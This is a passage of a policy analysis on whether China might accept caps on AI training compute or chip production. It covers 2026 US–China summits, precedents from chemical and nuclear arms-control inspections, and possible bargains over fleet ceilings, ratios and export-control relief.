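A production quota would conflict with this policy directly, partly because fabs improve by processing wafers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, written in early 2025, cites a press report that SMIC had raised the yield of its Ascend line from 20% to 40% in a year. Rhodium Group expects state money to keep covering the losses from low yields while Chinese fabs improve. A quota would slow that improvement, although SMIC could still gain experience from making phone processors on the same lines.

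A training-use cap would leave the fabs, their subsidies and most of their customers in place. It would also fit the "AI Plus" plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential uses by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Most of that work is inference, which a cap on large training runs would allow but a shortage of accelerators would slow.

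The cap would have drawbacks for China too. The MIRI draft's limit would stop Chinese developers from training new models as large as DeepSeek-R1. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would probably affect American developers first, since they have far more chips.

### What the three summits produced

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The published accounts record an agreement to talk about AI risks, but none mentions a limit on chips or computing power, or any way to verify one.

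Stan reports that AI safety was on the agenda in Beijing but that the US and China signed nothing on it, and that the US trade representative said afterwards that export controls on chips had not come up. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, says the two countries did agree to start a new round of AI safety talks.

China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first of these talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry also administers China's export controls on rare earths. A bargain linking AI limits to trade would therefore not need a new forum, though there is no public sign that either side has proposed such a bargain.

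In Washington, the leaders established an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), matches the White House fact sheet almost word for word on this point. The main difference, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" instead of AI. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

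Xi told Trump in Washington that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The remark was probably aimed at export controls, but a Chinese official could use the same argument against inspections, which are also a way of guarding against the other side.

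The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting agree less closely. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua article does not mention that agreement. The agreement Bessent described would extend one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included a means of verification.

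Trump spoke in Shenzhen against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington may therefore be an obstacle to a compute cap too, and may even be an obstacle before Beijing is.

Chips remained a trade dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced accelerators, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreement was unresolved afterwards. Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

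### Human control, sovereignty and the right to develop

In official texts, China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that it justifies holding countries back. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and calls for respect for national sovereignty. It opposes exclusive blocs, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The MIRI draft would deny AI chips to countries that did not join. That would be hard to reconcile with those principles, even if China helped run the system.

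The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists the risk that humans could lose control of AI, which gives negotiators some common ground. But Stan reports that Beijing has dismissed the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, so its concern about losing control does not yet seem to extend to slowing development.

In a briefing after the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi explained the principles of "fairness" and "reciprocity" on which the two countries had agreed to base their relationship. He defined fairness as not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" and reciprocity as neither side standing above the other, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang was not talking about chips, and diplomats often use such phrases loosely. But a treaty that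 gave the United States a permanently larger fleet of AI chips would be difficult to defend in those terms. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit also refers to fairness and reciprocity, so Chinese negotiators could cite Washington's own words.

Chinese scientists have gone further than their government, mostly on the use of AI. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and the computer scientist Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in a statement from a meeting in Beijing. The statement called for governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. A cap on training use would need a similar threshold for training runs. The statement did not propose limiting how many chips a country could make.

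The debate in the Chinese press also focuses more on developers than on hardware. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the leading Chinese business outlet Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the US-China dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That topic would be easier to start with than limits on chips, since neither government would have to open a fab or a military data centre to inspectors.

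### Inspections that China has accepted

China has let foreign inspectors into sensitive plants when the rules applied equally to other countries or when it received something in return. The best example of equal rules is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Chemical companies must declare their production of certain substances, and an international agency inspects their plants. China has hosted several hundred of these inspections. Declarations and routine inspections at chip plants would therefore have a precedent, although a leading fab's secrets are more valuable than those of most chemical plants.

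During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, China was wary of surprise inspections at any site another country chose. The final text lets an inspected country protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and lets three quarters of the agency's executive council stop a surprise inspection. No country has ever requested one.

A dispute in 1993 helps explain China's caution. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks in and around the Gulf before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The United States did not apologise. Chinese negotiators would probably want a chip treaty to penalise false accusations, or at least to require evidence before a surprise inspection.

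A uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province is a closer parallel to a fab, because it used foreign equipment and held many industrial secrets. When Russia supplied the plant's centrifuges in the 1990s, China let the IAEA apply safeguards there, including inspections, though the nuclear treaty did not require this of a recognised nuclear-weapon state. However, the secrets were largely Russian, and China could already make material for weapons on its own.

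Under pressure, China has accepted visits by American officials. US export rules allow officials to check that foreign buyers use American goods as declared, and China's Commerce Ministry had often delayed these checks. In October 2022, Washington announced that companies could lose access to American goods if their government kept blocking visits. The ministry cooperated, and within about two months the United States had cleared around two dozen Chinese companies. This pressure weakens as China replaces foreign suppliers, so Washington would have more influence over an inspection agreement now than later.

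Beijing's consent would not guarantee honest reporting from companies and local officials. In the early years of China's campaign against air pollution, some local governments protected their industries by underreporting emissions. This changed when the central government sent its own inspection teams. An agreement on chips might need similar inspections, because a province with a large fab would have its own reasons to hide a violation.

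Secrecy about numbers is probably a bigger problem than access to buildings. CSIS expects China to conceal its chip output and yields, and warns that the United States might learn of major advances only one or two years later. It also suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or other sites that already use a lot of electricity. This is an American analyst's reasoning about what a weaker rival would do, and it doesn't come from Chinese policy documents. But Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, has made the related argument that China's small nuclear force deterred an attack partly because an enemy could not be sure of destroying all of it. If Chinese planners think about AI chips in the same way, they may see an exact register of chips as riskier for China than for the United States.

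### Limits on fissile material, warheads and tests

The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1993, but countries have disagreed ever since about whether the treaty should also cover existing stocks. Pakistan has blocked negotiations for years because a ban on new production alone would preserve India's larger stock.

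China supports negotiations in principle and, like the other established nuclear powers, wants to leave existing stocks out. But it has kept open the option of producing more material for weapons. It probably stopped production around 1990, though unlike the United States, Russia, Britain and France, it has never formally announced a halt. Its stock of weapons plutonium is probably about 3 tonnes, compared with nearly 40 in the United States. A halt would preserve that gap, just as a production quota for chips would preserve the American lead in existing accelerators for several years.

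China's reports on civilian plutonium show how voluntary declarations can fail. In 1997 China and eight other countries agreed to report their civilian stocks to the IAEA every year. China stopped after its report for the end of 2016, which listed only about 41 kg. It was then building fast reactors and plants to separate plutonium from used fuel, which could greatly increase that amount. China has not publicly explained why it stopped, so the link to these projects is an inference. China might likewise declare its chip fabs while output was small and stop once output was large enough to matter. A binding duty to report would help only if stopping had automatic consequences, such as the loss of imported parts.

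Beijing has been more open about refusing limits on warheads. In 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, said China would gladly join nuclear talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. China has since expanded its own arsenal to more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. This gap gives China less reason to accept limits, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Xi did join Trump and Putin for talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the talks ended without a major deal (Lotz, 2026, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*).

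The United States leads China by about 8 to 1 in warheads and an estimated 12 to 1 in computing power. If Beijing considers the warhead gap too wide for a treaty, it would probably object even more to a treaty that fixed the computing gap in place. China has also used arms-control talks as leverage, suspending nuclear consultations with Washington in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It could suspend the sharing of chip data in the same way unless a treaty prevented it.

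In 1996 China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an important exception to its resistance to limits while it is behind. It had conducted only 45 tests, while the United States had conducted more than a thousand. But China had just finished a series of tests for newer warheads, so it gave up less than these totals suggest. In the negotiations, it also sought to make on-site inspections hard to start. The treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

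Test bans and training-use caps both restrict an activity without limiting stocks or factories. The 1996 test-ban treaty is therefore some evidence that Beijing could accept a training-use cap despite an American lead, perhaps after training the models it considers essential. The treaty is not comparable evidence that Beijing could accept a production quota.

### Possible bargains over ceilings and quotas

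The table compares three possible limits on the fleets estimated for the end of 2026. Fleet sizes are in H100-equivalents. The times are for one run of 10^27 FLOP on existing chips, under the same assumptions as the earlier breakout estimates.

| Bargain | American fleet | Chinese fleet | American time | Chinese time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present size | 36 million | 2.9 million | 19 hours | 10 days |
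| Ratio of five to one | 10 million | 2 million | 3 days | 14 days |
| Equal ceilings | 2.9 million | 2.9 million | 10 days | 10 days |

Equal ceilings suit China best on these numbers. At 2.9 million each, China would remove nothing, while American companies would give up 92% of their fleet. A ceiling of 5 million would suit China even better, because it could keep adding chips at its 2026 rate for about two years, while the United States would still have to remove 31 million. A ceiling would also interfere less with China's industrial policy than a quota would, because China could still make chips for replacement and export.

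That is the main reason to think Beijing might prefer a fleet ceiling to other hardware limits, but it depends on what Chinese leaders expect from their own fabs. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei alone could produce enough chips to fill a 5 million ceiling in three to five months. A government that believed this forecast would not want the ceiling. One that expected memory and lithography to constrain its chip production for a decade might see the ceiling as a way to limit the United States while giving up little itself.

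Beijing would also have to reveal where its chips were, including smuggled ones and those its armed forces use. It might demand that the ceiling include chips American companies own abroad, since those companies could otherwise move their surplus to another country.

Washington would have stronger objections. American companies would lose hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and the United States would lose the lead that lets it respond to a Chinese breakout by racing. It would also depend on an accurate count of China's chips, because hundreds of thousands of hidden chips would matter more once the American fleet had shrunk. The current administration has given no sign that it would accept such a large cut.

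A ratio would be easier for Washington to accept. A five-to-one ratio would still cut the American fleet by 72% and the Chinese fleet by 31%. Beijing would probably object to its lower status even if the numbers served its interests, as Japanese officers did under the naval treaties. American critics would object that the ratio allows China 20%, when the House committee wanted to keep it at or below 10%. One possible compromise is a ratio that moves towards equality over ten or fifteen years. China could then present the inequality as temporary, though the United States would have to trust China to keep complying after it caught up.

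A freeze would be the simplest of these bargains to carry out because it would not require destroying any chips. But it would make the present American lead permanent, and Fu's answer on nuclear weapons suggests how Beijing would respond. The United States is adding more than 20 million H100-equivalents a year, and American companies would object to a freeze because it would leave new data centres without chips.

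A freeze on yearly production would be worse for China than a freeze on fleets. The United States adds about 18 times as much computing power each year as Chinese makers do, but its fleet is about 12 times as large as China's. If both kept adding chips at those rates for three years and retired none, the American fleet would reach about 96 million and the Chinese fleet 6.2 million, a ratio of more than 15 to 1.

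Equal production quotas would reverse this. If China and the United States could each add 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted five years, each country's fleet would eventually settle at 5.5 million. China could continue at its 2026 rate but would have to cancel most of its planned expansion. Yearly American additions would fall by about 95%, which would devastate Nvidia and badly hurt TSMC. Taiwan, which might not be allowed to sign the treaty, would bear much of its cost.

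### Chips or tools in return for limits

The United States could offer to relax export controls if China limited its production. Chinese chipmakers badly need foreign memory and tools, so the offer should have some value, but the details create problems.

Better lithography machines would be the most attractive thing Washington could offer Beijing, but also the most dangerous. They would raise China's surge capacity, so a quota would be holding back a much stronger industry, and China would keep the machines if it later left the agreement.

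Spare parts and maintenance would be safer for Washington to offer, because it could withdraw them. Rhodium Group reports that Dutch and Japanese firms could still service equipment in Chinese fabs in early 2025, despite American pressure to stop. The firms argued that if they left, Chinese engineers would take over the work and the firms would no longer know what the fabs were doing. An agreement could guarantee this service in return for fab declarations. Beijing might object to making declarations in return for service it partly had already, and Washington would be helping fabs it has spent years trying to slow down.

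Finished accelerators would give China computing power without improving its chip plants. The licensed H200s were a small test of this idea, and Beijing largely turned them down. Its distrust is understandable, since Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and said three months later that it would allow them again. China could ask for several years' supply in advance, but a stock large enough to protect it from a cut-off would also add to its breakout reserve.

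High-bandwidth memory might be a better basis for a deal. Huawei needs it immediately, and foreign suppliers could tell inspectors exactly how many stacks they had sold. A million stacks would be enough for about 125,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 96,000 H100-equivalents, before packaging losses. Delivering the memory regularly, instead of letting China build a large stockpile, would keep China's chip output visible and make that output easier to stop. Beijing would see its dependence on these deliveries as a weakness, and would probably refuse if the deal also limited CXMT's own memory plants. Without that limit, the imports would add to Chinese production.

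American opposition to any such exchange is already organised. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, an issue brief from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urged Trump before the September summit to preserve American leverage on technology and not trade away strategic advantages. Washington tightened its chip controls again two months later. Beijing could reasonably doubt that any relief would survive the next change of policy. American officials, citing the missing plutonium reports, could doubt that China would keep making declarations.
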